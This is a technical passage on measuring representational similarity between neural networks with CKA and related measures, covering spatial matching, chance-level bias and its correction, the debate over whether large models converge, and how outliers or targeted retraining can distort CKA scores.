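Wald and colleagues justify ignoring position with a thought experiment. A classifier trained on rotated images may learn to give an object the same channel vectors however it is rotated, but at different positions in the grid. It can then recognise the object regardless of rotation, but a measure tied to position would miss this. However, their measure ignores any reordering, so it also treats the channel vectors of a face as identical to the same vectors in a scrambled order. The measure therefore suits a classifier that pools its last layer better than a network whose later layers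 depend on the arrangement.

### The cost of matching

Finding the best reordering is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve in time proportional to the cube of the number of positions. Wald and colleagues mistakenly describe it as NP-hard, a label for problems with no known efficient solution, although their own runtime analysis gives this cubic figure. Williams and colleagues cite the same result for matching neurons.

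Cubic time is still slow for early layers. On one processor core, the fastest exact solver that Wald and colleagues tried took 4 milliseconds per pair of images for a 16-by-16 grid, 70 milliseconds for 32 by 32 and 1.5 seconds for 64 by 64. At 1.5 seconds each, the 500,500 matchings for a set of 1,000 images would take almost nine days.

Their approximation sorts the channel vectors in each image by length, divides them into groups, and finds the best matching only within corresponding groups. On the 64-by-64 grid, matching in groups of 128 vectors was about 35 times as fast as using the exact solver and reached 93% of the best total similarity. Groups of 512 reached 97%, compared with 58% without any matching.

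### Overlapping crops and image retrieval

The matched similarity is never lower than the flattened one, because leaving the positions in place is one of the permitted reorderings. Unrelated images also become more similar, so the method is useful only if it raises the similarity of related images more.

Wald and colleagues tested this by cutting two 64-by-64-pixel squares from the same small photograph, one from the upper left and one from the lower left, so that they shared 69% of their pixels. They passed crops from many photographs through a residual network and compared the resulting representations with a Gaussian kernel. With fixed positions, the representations of two crops from the same photograph were hardly more similar than those of crops from different photographs until the last layer, after the network had pooled many times. With matching, they were clearly more similar at every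 depth.

A larger experiment used EgoObjects, a set of video frames that show the same scenes from different viewpoints. For each of 2,000 query images, Wald and colleagues retrieved the most similar of 5,000 others, leaving out frames from the same video. They scored the result by how well the objects in the two images agreed, using the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement. These are the scores with cosine similarity:

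| Model | Fixed positions | Matched positions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPSeg | 0.280 | 0.835 |
| SAM | 0.614 | 0.804 |
| BiT-50 | 0.750 | 0.846 |
| CLIP | 0.784 | 0.858 |
| DinoV2-Giant | 0.827 | 0.876 |

The gains were largest for CLIPSeg and SAM, which mark out regions of an image and have larger grids. The gains shrank as the collection grew. For DinoV2-Giant, the gain was 0.075 with 2,500 images to search and 0.032 with 10,000, probably because a larger collection is more likely to contain a similar scene that happens to line up. On street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, matching improved the results for cosine similarity only slightly, by 0.008 to 0.032 on a different score, and the results for plain dot products were mixed.

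These experiments show that comparing images position by position works poorly when the objects in them move. They don't show that matching is better than pooling, which also ignores position and takes almost no computation. Wald and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their method with the usual retrieval techniques, which represent each image as a single vector.

They also examined whether images with similar representations get similar predictions. For seven ImageNet classifiers and three kernels, they correlated the similarity of two images in the last hidden layer with the difference between their predicted class probabilities. A good measure should give a strongly negative correlation. Matching made the correlation more negative in 19 of 21 cases, but the strongest was only −0.33, so similarity accounted for at most about a tenth of the variation in the differences between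 predictions.

### How much matching changes CKA

Wald and colleagues computed CKA between the fixed and matched tables for the same layer and got scores below 1, as in the example with A, B and C. The scores were lowest in early layers, where the grids are large.

The effect on comparisons between layers was smaller and less consistent. Switching to matched tables changed the CKA between two layers of a residual network by at most about 0.2 in either direction on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The early layers became less similar to each other on CIFAR-100 but more similar on Tiny ImageNet. Between separately trained networks on CIFAR-100, matching mostly lowered the scores, with changes from −0.175 to +0.025.

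Wald and colleagues concluded that they could not recommend either kind of table for comparing networks, because hardly any benchmarks test which one gives the better answer. A difference of 0.1 between two published CKA scores could therefore come from different ways of handling positions.

### Matched similarities are not always a valid kernel

A table of similarities K is a valid Gram matrix if its entries are the dot products of some set of feature vectors. In that case, aᵀKa is the squared length of a weighted sum of those vectors, so aᵀKa ≥ 0 for every list of weights a. Matrices that meet this condition are called positive semidefinite, and every such matrix is a valid Gram matrix. The flattened and pooled tables always meet it because their entries are dot products of actual feature vectors. The matched table comes from a separate maximisation for each pair of images, so there may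 be no single set of vectors whose dot products give all its entries.

Images A, C, D and E above, together with a blank image, (0, 0), provide a counterexample when their weights are −2, −2, 1, 1 and 2. The similarities of the images with themselves contribute 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 12 to aᵀKa. A and C each have a similarity of 1 with both D and E, which contributes −16, and the similarity between D and E contributes 2. The total is −2, but a squared length can't be negative. Centering the table leaves this total unchanged because the weights add up to zero.

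Chemists had met the problem earlier, when they compared molecules by matching their atoms. Vert (2008), in *The optimal assignment kernel is not positive definite*, disproved a published claim that such matching always gives a valid kernel. His counterexample uses a Gaussian kernel and six objects, each a different pair of corners of a square. If the four sides get a weight of 1 and the two diagonals a weight of −2, the weights add up to zero and the weighted sum of kernel values over all pairs of objects is negative, which is impossible for a valid kernel.

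Matching is safe for some ways of comparing the parts. Kriege, Giscard and Wilson (2016), in *On Valid Optimal Assignment Kernels and Applications to Graph Classification*, proved that it gives a valid kernel if the similarity k between parts is never negative and satisfies

k(x, y) ≥ min(k(x, z), k(z, y))

for any three parts. In words, no third part may be more similar to both x and y than they are to each other. A kernel that scores 1 for identical parts and 0 for all others meets this condition, which is why A, B and C alone cause no trouble. Dot products of channel vectors generally don't meet it. The vectors e₁ and e₂ have a similarity of 0, but each has a similarity of 1 with e₁ + e₂.

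CKA can still be computed from an invalid table. *SOTAlign* (2026) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between two centered matrices written as long vectors, and any two nonzero vectors have such an angle. A layer compared with itself still scores 1. *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) states that CKA lies between 0 and 1 for kernels, but an invalid table does not guarantee this. For example, if a second network has a single neuron that responds to the five images in the counterexample with 0, 0, 3, 3 and 4, its CKA with the matched table is −0.08.

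Other interpretations of CKA fail too. The score is no longer a sum of squared covariances between features, and its weights are no longer variances, because some of the eigenvalues used as weights are negative. Some squared distances between weighted averages of images also become negative.

In practice, the damage depends on the size of the negative eigenvalues, which are easy to compute from the centered table. Vert notes that a given dataset may produce none, and that researchers often remove them by replacing the table with the nearest valid one. *A Survey on Graph Kernels* (2019) notes that support vector machines often work well with invalid kernels, though without the usual guarantees. This gives some support for using matched similarities in classification, but it doesn't show that CKA scores based on them are meaningful.

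### Convolutional grids and transformer tokens

How positions are treated also matters when the two networks divide an image differently. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a vector, called a token. Attention can combine information from all the tokens, whereas a convolutional layer combines only nearby positions. Many vision transformers also have a class token, which does not correspond to any patch and is used to classify the image.

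A transformer usually has a different number of tokens than a convolutional network has grid positions, so treating each position as an extra sample would require resizing one of them. Comparing n-by-n Gram matrices, where n is the number of images, avoids this. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) used CKA this way in an early comparison of the two designs, with models trained mostly on a collection of 300 million images.

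Early and late layers were much more alike in the transformers than in the residual networks, where layers grouped by similarity into distinct stages. The lower half of the residual network's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer's, and the upper half resembled roughly the next third. The transformer's last layers had no close counterpart in the residual network.

The transformer's access to distant parts of the image accounted for some of the difference. Each attention layer has several heads, some drawing on nearby patches and others on the whole image. Raghu and colleagues selected different groups of heads from the transformer's first block and compared their outputs with the early residual layers. The greater a group's average attention distance, the lower its CKA with those layers.

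A CKA score for whole layers does not show whether both networks keep the same information in the same place. One study took the vector at a single position in the last block and computed its CKA with the pixels of each image patch, across many images. This isolates one pair of positions from the double sum in the numerator of CKA on flattened features. Transformer tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to their own patch. In the residual network, a position's vector was about equally similar to patches over a wide area.

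Much of this contrast between the transformer and the convolutional network came from how each produces its classification. The residual network averages over all positions before classifying, while the transformer uses its class token. When Raghu and colleagues trained a transformer that averaged its tokens instead, the tokens were much less closely tied to their own patches. A linear readout on one of its final tokens classified images about as well as a readout on all of them pooled, whereas single patch tokens in the ordinary transformer did poorly.

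Wald and colleagues later repeated their overlapping-crop test on a vision transformer. They chose a displacement that was not a whole number of patches, so that the two crops would not produce the same tokens in a different order. Matching again separated crops of the same photograph from unrelated ones better than fixed positions did. But similarities were much lower overall than in the residual network and changed differently with depth, and the researchers could not identify why. Matching also takes less computation for transformers, because they reduce the image to a small number of tokens at the start. A 224-by-224 image cut into 16-by-16-pixel patches gives 196 patch tokens, fewer than the smallest grid in the timing experiment.

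## Chance similarity in small samples, and whether large models converge

Two unrelated representations can have a linear CKA above 0.9 when both have many more features than there are inputs, as is normal for brain recordings and common for large models. A high score is therefore evidence of similarity only if it exceeds the score unrelated data of the same kind would give.

### The chance level of linear CKA

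Suppose X and Y each have n rows and p columns, and every entry is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. After centering the columns, linear CKA is ‖YᵀX‖² divided by the product of ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖.

The numerator is the sum of p² squared dot products, each between two unrelated columns. Each squared dot product averages n − 1, so the numerator averages p²(n − 1).

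The matrix XᵀX has p diagonal entries, which are the squared lengths of the columns, and their squares average (n − 1)(n + 1). The other p(p − 1) entries are dot products of different columns, and their squares average n − 1. The average of ‖XᵀX‖² is therefore

p(n − 1)(n + 1) + p(p − 1)(n − 1) = p(n − 1)(n + p).

The same holds for Y, so for large matrices

CKA ≈ p²(n − 1) / (p(n − 1)(n + p)) = p/(n + p).

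| Features | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

For layers of different widths, the chance level is the geometric mean of p₁/(n + p₁) and p₂/(n + p₂), so it approaches 1 only if both widths are much larger than n. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) quotes nearly the same formula, which Smilde and colleagues had derived for the RV coefficient.

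The inflation also hides real differences in similarity. Suppose each neuron in Y has a correlation of r with one neuron in X and none with the rest. With unlimited inputs, linear CKA would be r². With n inputs and p neurons in each layer, the computed score is about (r²n + p)/(n + p). For r = 0.5, 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, the score is 0.93 instead of 0.25, while unrelated layers of the same size score 0.91. Gröger, Wen and Brbić proved in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that with n fixed, the score tends to 1 as the layers get wider, however weak the real relation.

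Real activations are correlated and have unequal variances, so p/(n + p) can be far off. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give a formula that covers any two layers. It defines the chance level as the average CKA over every way of shuffling the rows of Y, which breaks the link between the two sets of responses. With K and L as the centered Gram matrices, this average is exactly

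√(PR(K) · PR(L)) / (n − 1), where PR(K) = (tr K)²/‖K‖².

The participation ratio (PR) measures the effective number of directions in which the activations vary. It is 50 if the variance is spread equally over 50 directions, and close to 1 if one direction accounts for nearly all of it.

The formula follows from averaging L over all shuffles. The average's diagonal entries are all equal, its off-diagonal entries are all equal, and its rows sum to zero, so it must be H multiplied by tr L/(n − 1). Its inner product with K is tr K · tr L/(n − 1). Shuffling leaves both norms unchanged, so dividing by their product gives the formula.

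In the cat, dog and truck example, the two networks had a linear CKA of 0.96. There are six ways to pair one network's three responses with the other's, which give scores of 0.96, 0.59 and 0.31, each occurring twice. The chance level is the average of these scores, 0.62.

### Removing the diagonal

The inflation comes mainly from the diagonal of the Gram matrix. An input's score with itself is its squared length, which is about p in the Gaussian example. Its scores with other inputs can be positive or negative and are typically only about √p in size. As p grows, both Gram matrices increasingly resemble multiples of the identity matrix, so the CKA between them is high.

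The modified RV coefficient sets both diagonals to zero before taking the cosine. This removes most of the inflation, but a little remains if the columns are centered first. Each row of a centered Gram matrix sums to zero, so a large positive diagonal entry makes the other entries slightly negative on average. Both matrices share this tendency, so unrelated layers with 1,000 features and 100 inputs still score about 0.09.

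Song and colleagues derived an estimator of HSIC, the numerator of CKA, that removes the remainder too. Let K̃ and L̃ be the uncentered Gram matrices with zeros on their diagonals. Then

HSIC_u(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − (2/(n − 2)) 1ᵀK̃L̃1] / (n(n − 3)).

The second and third terms do the centering, using only products of kernel entries that compare two different inputs. The estimator needs at least four inputs, and its average over repeated samples of inputs is the true HSIC. Using it for all three HSIC values in CKA gives debiased CKA, which can be negative.

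Shi and colleagues show that debiased CKA averages exactly zero over all shuffles, and that its mean square is 2/(n(n − 3)) for n inputs. Shuffled scores therefore typically lie within about 0.014 of zero for 100 inputs and 0.0014 for 1,024, regardless of layer width.

An unbiased estimate of HSIC also lets researchers process a large dataset in small batches. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith used this to compare wide and deep networks. Their method, minibatch CKA, averages each of the three HSIC terms over the batches and then takes the ratio. Averaging ordinary CKA over the batches would leave the scores inflated by the small batch size. Two unrelated layers of 1,000 features each would score about 0.80 on batches of 256 examples, however many batches were averaged.

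### Brain recordings and shuffled controls

Murphy and colleagues showed how much the correction matters by comparing a random matrix of 1,024 inputs by 1,024 features with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 features. By the formula above, ordinary CKA should rise from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range. The modified RV coefficient and debiased CKA both correctly showed no similarity.

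Murphy and colleagues then compared two image classifiers, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. Three people's fMRI scans, which measure blood flow, covered 720 of the pictures, and three people's MEG scans, which measure magnetic fields outside the head, covered 1,854. They computed CKA with the recordings matched to the right pictures, with the recordings shuffled across pictures, and with random numbers in place of the recordings.

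Ordinary CKA was high even for random numbers. It rose through the layers of both classifiers with real recordings, whether or not they were shuffled. Recordings in the correct order scored slightly higher than shuffled ones for fMRI, but no higher for MEG. Debiased CKA was zero for random and shuffled data and slightly positive for fMRI in the correct order. It showed no alignment for MEG. A researcher who used ordinary CKA without the shuffled control could have concluded that both classifiers process images much as the brain does.

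Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA partly measures the general structure of brain data, separately from the response to each picture. A simple explanation is that shuffling the recordings preserves their participation ratio, the effective number of directions in the data, and this ratio sets the chance level.

### When the neurons are a sample too

The correction so far assumes that the columns of X include every neuron in the layer. This is true for an artificial network but not for a brain region, where electrodes record only a small fraction of the neurons. Xiong and colleagues therefore treat both the inputs and the neurons as random samples.

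The correct score therefore depends on whether the columns are the whole layer or a sample of neurons from a much larger population. In the Gaussian example with 1,000 features and 100 inputs, the score was 0.91. If the columns are the whole layer, the two layers are unrelated and 0.91 is far too high. If each column is instead one neuron from a vast population, then averaged over that population, each input has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0 with every other input. The two populations then have the same geometry, so their true CKA is 1 and 0.91 is too low. With 100 neurons from each population and 1,000 inputs, the score would be only 0.09. Reducing this error requires more neurons, and adding only inputs makes it worse.

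Xiong and colleagues proved that no estimator can fully remove the bias when the neurons are sampled. In their counterexample, every neuron in the first system responds to the inputs in the same way, φ₁. In the second system, a share q of the neurons respond as φ₁ and the rest as φ₂, which is uncorrelated with φ₁. The true CKA is

q / √(q² + (1 − q)²).

If an experimenter records p₂ neurons from the second system, the number of the φ₁ type follows a binomial distribution. For any rule that converts the recording into an estimate, the average estimate is a polynomial in q of degree at most p₂. The true CKA is not a polynomial, so the average estimate can't match it over any range of q. This proof does not apply to a layer whose neurons are all known.

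The square root and the division in CKA cause the problem. The squared centered kernel distance (CKD²), described earlier, has neither, because it only adds and subtracts HSIC(K, K), HSIC(L, L) and HSIC(K, L). Xiong and colleagues divide each Gram matrix by the number of neurons in its system, then estimate HSIC(K, L) with the formula of Song and colleagues. For HSIC(K, K) and HSIC(L, L), they apply that formula to every pair of different neurons within a system and average the results, so that no input or neuron is compared with itself. This makes the estimate of CKD² unbiased.

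They also bounded its variance. With ε = 1/n + 1/p₁ + 1/p₂,

Var < C (CKD² · ε + ε²).

The constant C depends on how extreme the neurons' responses can be. The rate doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are, so natural photographs need not require much more data than simple patterns. The bound also tightens as the two systems become more alike.

The sum in ε shows whether more inputs or more neurons would help. With 1,000 inputs and 100 neurons from each system, ε is 0.021. Ten times as many inputs would lower it only to 0.020, and ten times as many neurons to 0.003. Xiong and colleagues therefore advise recording roughly as many neurons as inputs. The variance followed the predicted pattern in convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and in recordings from three visual areas of two macaques. The variance of CKA changed with n and p very differently across settings.

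The bound shows how fast the error shrinks, but it is too loose to serve as an error bar. To estimate error bars, Xiong and colleagues recommend resampling the inputs and neurons, except when the distance is near zero.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

How much similarity to expect by chance is central to a dispute about whether large models converge. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) argued that networks' representations converge on a shared model of reality as the networks grow and train on more data, even if some learn from images and others from text. The title refers to Plato's theory that physical objects are shadows of ideal forms.

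Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, describe the experiment behind the claim that large models converge. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and compared the two sets of activations. Better language models were more similar to the vision models. CKA showed only a weak trend, so Huh and colleagues relied on a measure of shared neighbours.

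Let N_X(i) be the k inputs closest to input i in the first representation, and N_Y(i) the k closest in the second. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of neighbours in common:

(1/n) Σ_i |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

Huh and colleagues used k = 10 nearest neighbors. For unrelated representations, the score averages k/(n − 1), or 0.0098 for 1,024 inputs, regardless of the representations' width. The score depends only on which inputs are nearest to each other, so stretching all distances in a way that keeps their order doesn't change it, but can change CKA.

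They also used CKNNA, a version of CKA restricted to neighbours. Let M_X be an n-by-n table with a 1 wherever j is among the k nearest neighbours of i in the first representation, and a 0 elsewhere. M_Y is the same for the second, and A has a 1 only where both do. With ∘ for entry-by-entry multiplication,

CKNNA = ⟨H(A∘K)H, H(A∘L)H⟩ / (‖H(M_X∘K)H‖ ‖H(M_Y∘L)H‖).

K and L are the linear Gram matrices. A pair of inputs adds to the numerator only if the two are neighbours in both representations, and their similarity scores then count as they do in CKA. When k is n − 1, all pairs of distinct inputs are included, and only the diagonal is left out.

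### Calibrating the scores against chance

In February 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić pointed out that larger models would look more similar to one another by chance. Larger models have wider layers, which raises the CKA score expected by chance. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the highest score over all pairs of layers. Two models with 10 layers each have 100 pairs, while two with 32 layers each have 1,024, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 100.

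*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects for both effects by shuffling. For each shuffle, Gröger, Wen and Brbić put the inputs of one model in a random order, the same for all its layers, and recorded the highest score over all pairs of layers. They repeated this at least 200 times and took the 95th percentile, τ, of these scores together with the real one. The calibrated score is

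max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0),

where s is the real score. A perfect match still scores 1, and anything at or below τ scores 0.

They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same 1,024 pictures and captions. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language models' ability before and after calibration. The Procrustes result, which measures distance after the best rotation, comes from 48 of the pairs.

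| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

All 204 pairs remained more similar than chance on both kinds of measure. Similarity still increased with model ability on measures that use neighbours, but this trend mostly disappeared on measures that use all distances. Videos and their captions gave a similar result. Gröger, Wen and Brbić instead proposed that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on how far apart they are. They called this the "Aristotelian" hypothesis, after Plato's student.

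Part of the evidence about distances is weak. It comes from a test of whether models agree on exact distances between neighbours, which used Gaussian CKA with a very small bandwidth. Almost any two layers score near 1 at such a bandwidth. The raw scores in this test were also near 1, and the calibrated scores were about zero, so the test may have had little chance of detecting agreement.

### Neighbours in larger collections

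Two months later, Koepke and colleagues questioned the evidence from neighbours as well. In a small collection, a picture's nearest neighbours may be only loosely related to it because there is nothing closer. In a large collection, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with others taken from the same angle, while a language model matches the caption with others about the same make of car.

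Koepke and colleagues compared the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA. With k = 10, the mutual nearest-neighbour score was 0.135 for the original 1,024 pairs, an average of only 1.35 shared neighbours out of ten. The score fell to 0.008 when they searched 15 million pairs. This is still about 12,000 times the chance level, but it means that the models share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. When k was instead set to 1% of the collection's size, the score held steady as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. They also found that the tendency of more capable language models to align more closely with vision models levels off for recent models.

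On this view, comparing ten neighbours out of 1,024 already measures coarse structure, so the result that survived calibration was not especially local. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern with photographs from another dataset. As the number of images rose from 256 to 16,384, the median score for vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while the score for pairs of small language models trained from different random starts hardly changed. Keeping k fixed therefore doesn't force the score down, and the drop reflects real disagreement over fine detail.

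### Distances, spanning trees and the choice of layer

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that neighbour scores and CKA differ in two ways at once, since neighbour scores are local and ignore the size of distances, while CKA is global and takes it into account. To separate these differences, the paper used the minimum spanning tree, the n − 1 links that connect all n inputs with the smallest total length. The share of links that two models' trees have in common is a global measure that ignores exact distances. After the same calibration, this share also grew with model ability.

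They then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the models, using

exp(−|log d_X − log d_Y| / t),

where d_X and d_Y are the two lengths after rescaling. As they lowered t from 1 to 0.0001, the trend flattened for both neighbours and trees. They interpret this as convergence in which inputs are related, with much weaker convergence in distances. But their stricter settings demand a great deal. At t = 0.01, a difference of 1% in length already cuts a link's weight to 0.37, and a difference of 10% cuts it to almost nothing.

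The tree is also less global than it appears. Shi and colleagues note that it always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In their comparison of vision and language models, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The remaining links still matched more often than chance for nearly all pairs of models, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that these matches became more common as the models grew.

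Shi and colleagues also dispute that the CKA trend disappears under calibration. When researchers calibrate the highest score over all layers, the pair of layers with the highest chance level sets the threshold τ, and this may not be the pair with the highest score. Suppose the best-matching layers score 0.40 in a small model and 0.50 in a large one, with a chance level of 0.10 in both. If other layers have chance levels of 0.30 in the small model and 0.45 in the large one, similarity appears to fall from about 0.14 to 0.09 after calibration. Calibrating the best-matching layers alone would instead show a rise from about 0.33 to 0.44.

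They tested this on four families of language models, measuring the rank correlation between linear CKA and model size within each family.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw scores grew faster than the threshold. When fixed layers were compared instead, either halfway through the models or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. For debiased CKA, calibration changed the trend by no more than 0.06. A change this small is expected for a measure whose chance level is already zero. It is hard to reconcile with the earlier drop from 0.65 to −0.01, although the two studies measured the trend differently.

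However, their explanation is incomplete. They predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum would preserve the sign of the trend on LLaMA-1, but the trend reversed to −0.88. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each had only three model sizes, too few for a statistically significant trend.

The fixed-layer results also depend on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues limited extreme values and scaled each row to length 1. With both steps, and after subtracting the chance level, the trends halfway through the BLOOMZ models were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mutual neighbours. When Shi and colleagues scaled the rows without limiting extreme values, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. In this model family, a few extreme activations can determine whether either measure shows convergence.

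## Changing CKA without changing what a network computes

In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022), Davari, Horoi and colleagues worked out how much a few extreme activations can change CKA. They compared a layer's activations with a copy in which they had moved some of the points. Linear CKA between the two could fall close to zero even though the same linear classifier still classified both versions correctly.

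### Moving part of the data

Take centered activations X and let S be a subset containing a share ρ of the inputs. Leave S in place and shift every other point by a distance c in one direction v. Davari and colleagues proved that, as c grows, the linear CKA between X and the shifted copy approaches

(ρ/(1 − ρ)) · (‖m_S‖² / E‖x‖²) · √PR(X).

Here m_S is the mean of the points in S, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the points, and PR is the participation ratio, or effective number of directions. The product of the first two factors is the share of the variance that lies between the means of the two groups. The formula does not depend on the direction v. Once the shift is large, almost all the variation in the copy comes from which group each point belongs to, so CKA measures how well that split matches the geometry of X.

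The shift has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are orthogonal to v. Likewise, if a flat boundary separates the two groups, a shift parallel to the boundary leaves every point at the same distance from it.

To test the theorem, Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two unit cubes in 1,000 dimensions, with centres 1.1 apart. When they moved one cube in a random direction, linear CKA quickly fell below 0.2. The theorem gives a limit of 0.11 for these cubes, and the same algebra shows that the score is below 0.2 after a move of 12 units. This is a modest distance for the data, since two random points in one cube are typically 13 units apart. Gaussian CKA also fell, except when the kernel width was 0.2 times the median distance, where it stayed the same.

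They repeated the test on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, using its last hidden layer's responses to 10,000 training images. Moving the responses to one class parallel to the boundaries between classes brought linear CKA close to 0, although a single linear classifier was more than 90% accurate on both the original and the moved responses. Moving the response to a single image had the same effect, but it had to be moved much farther.

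### One outlier among 101 points

A small example shows how much one input can matter. Suppose a layer gives 101 inputs mutually orthogonal activations, all of length 1. Their centered Gram matrix is H, which has 100 eigenvalues equal to 1, so the participation ratio is 100. Now move one point very far away in a direction that no other point uses. The formula gives the same limit whichever of the two groups moves, so S can be the single point. Then ρ/(1 − ρ) is 1/100, and the ratio of squared lengths is 1 because all the centered points are equally long. The limit is

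(1/100) · 1 · √100 = 1/√100 = 0.1.

A move of three times the original length lowers CKA to 0.78, and a move of ten times lowers it to 0.20. Yet every possible labelling of the points remains linearly separable. Because the original activations are linearly independent, any choice of labels has a readout that produces it. The same readout weights still work after the move because they have no component in the new direction.

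An outlier can also raise the score. Suppose two layers respond to 1,000 ordinary inputs along 50 uncorrelated directions of variance 1, and the directions in one layer are unrelated to those in the other. Their linear CKA is 0. Then add one input that both layers represent with a length of 200, in a direction of its own. The ordinary inputs have a typical length of 7. Each ordinary direction has a squared singular value of 1,000 and the new one has about 40,000, so

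CKA ≈ 40,000² / (40,000² + 50 × 1,000²) = 0.97.

Suppose instead that the two layers respond identically to the ordinary inputs, but each has a different outlier. The shared directions contribute only 50 × 1,000² to the numerator, and CKA is 0.03.

Outliers of this kind don't affect debiased CKA, because each one changes only its similarity with itself, which the estimator leaves out. A group of outliers that resemble one another can still affect it.

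### Dominant images in wide and deep networks

Groups of outliers appear in ordinary training and cause the block structure described earlier. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith reported in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* that blocks appear when a network is large relative to its training set. Narrower networks developed them too when trained on fewer images. Layers outside the blocks were often similar across networks of different widths and depths, but the layers inside were unique to each network.

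*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* reports that most images had small values along a layer's main direction of variation, while the dominant images that caused the blocks had values orders of magnitude above the median. The dominant images had blue backgrounds in one training run of a 164-layer residual network and white backgrounds in another run of the same design. Leaving out the most dominant 10% of test images eliminated the block in all three runs examined, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough.

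To check that colour was responsible, the researchers filled each image with the colour of its top left pixel. Solid blue images activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs had, while solid white ones had much less effect. The second network showed the opposite pattern.

Layers within one network therefore share their outliers, which raises CKA. Networks from different runs can have different outliers, which lowers it. The calculations above give CKA values of 0.97 and 0.03, respectively, for extreme versions of these cases. Nguyen and colleagues used minibatch CKA, which leaves out each image's similarity with itself, so the blocks must come from similarities between different dominant images.

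Networks can perform well without blocks. Randomly altering colours during training weakened the blocks, and penalising the main direction of variation removed them without harming accuracy on new images. But blocks do carry some information about what their layers contribute. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, deleting some of the layers inside a block barely reduced accuracy, so those layers were contributing little.

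### Training a network to produce a chosen CKA table

Davari and colleagues also changed CKA by retraining whole networks. Let M_ij be the CKA between layers i and j of a network, and T_ij a value chosen in advance. Starting from a trained network, they minimised

L_distill + λ Σ ln cosh(M_ij − T_ij).

The first term penalises departures from the original network's outputs, and the second penalises departures from the target table. During training they lowered λ whenever validation accuracy had fallen too far and raised it otherwise. The results table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for three kinds of target.

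| Target | Convolutional network, linear CKA | Convolutional network, Gaussian CKA | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 85.9% | 88.7% |
| First and last layers similar | 85.4% | 85.5% | 88.3% |
| All layers similar | 85.5% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| All layers dissimilar | 85.4% | 84.3% | 85.2% |

Other targets were pictures, including a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot. The networks' CKA tables came to resemble the pictures, and accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%. The method also made wide residual networks produce nearly the same CKA table as a narrow one. Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 93.2% in the network five times the standard width.

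The objective did not specify how the activations should change. In the network trained to make all layers similar, the last-hidden-layer activations for a group of images from one class had moved far from the rest, much like the shifted subsets in the theorem.

The retrained convolutional networks were also about as accurate as the original on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images, averaging 65.5% to 66.0% against the original's 66.0%. Networks with very different CKA tables can therefore perform almost equally well. But retraining could change every layer, and Davari and colleagues did not test whether the old and new layers were interchangeable, so some of the change in CKA may reflect a real change in how the networks reach their answers.

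### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Networks can also have high CKA because they receive the same inputs. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on random labels and with an untrained one. The early layers had high CKA, although their filters looked very different and their features differed in how useful they were to a linear classifier.

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* explains that similarities between the inputs carry over into both networks' Gram matrices, because two nearly identical photographs usually produce similar activations even in a random network. It proposes subtracting from each Gram matrix the part that a linear regression on the input similarities predicts, then computing CKA on what remains. After this correction, two random residual networks scored 0.43, while a pretrained network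 and its fine-tuned version scored 0.72.

When all the matrices are centered, the correction works like a partial correlation. Suppose two layers have a CKA of 0.9 with each other and each also has a CKA of 0.9 with the inputs. The corrected score is

(0.9 − 0.9²) / (1 − 0.9²) = 0.47.
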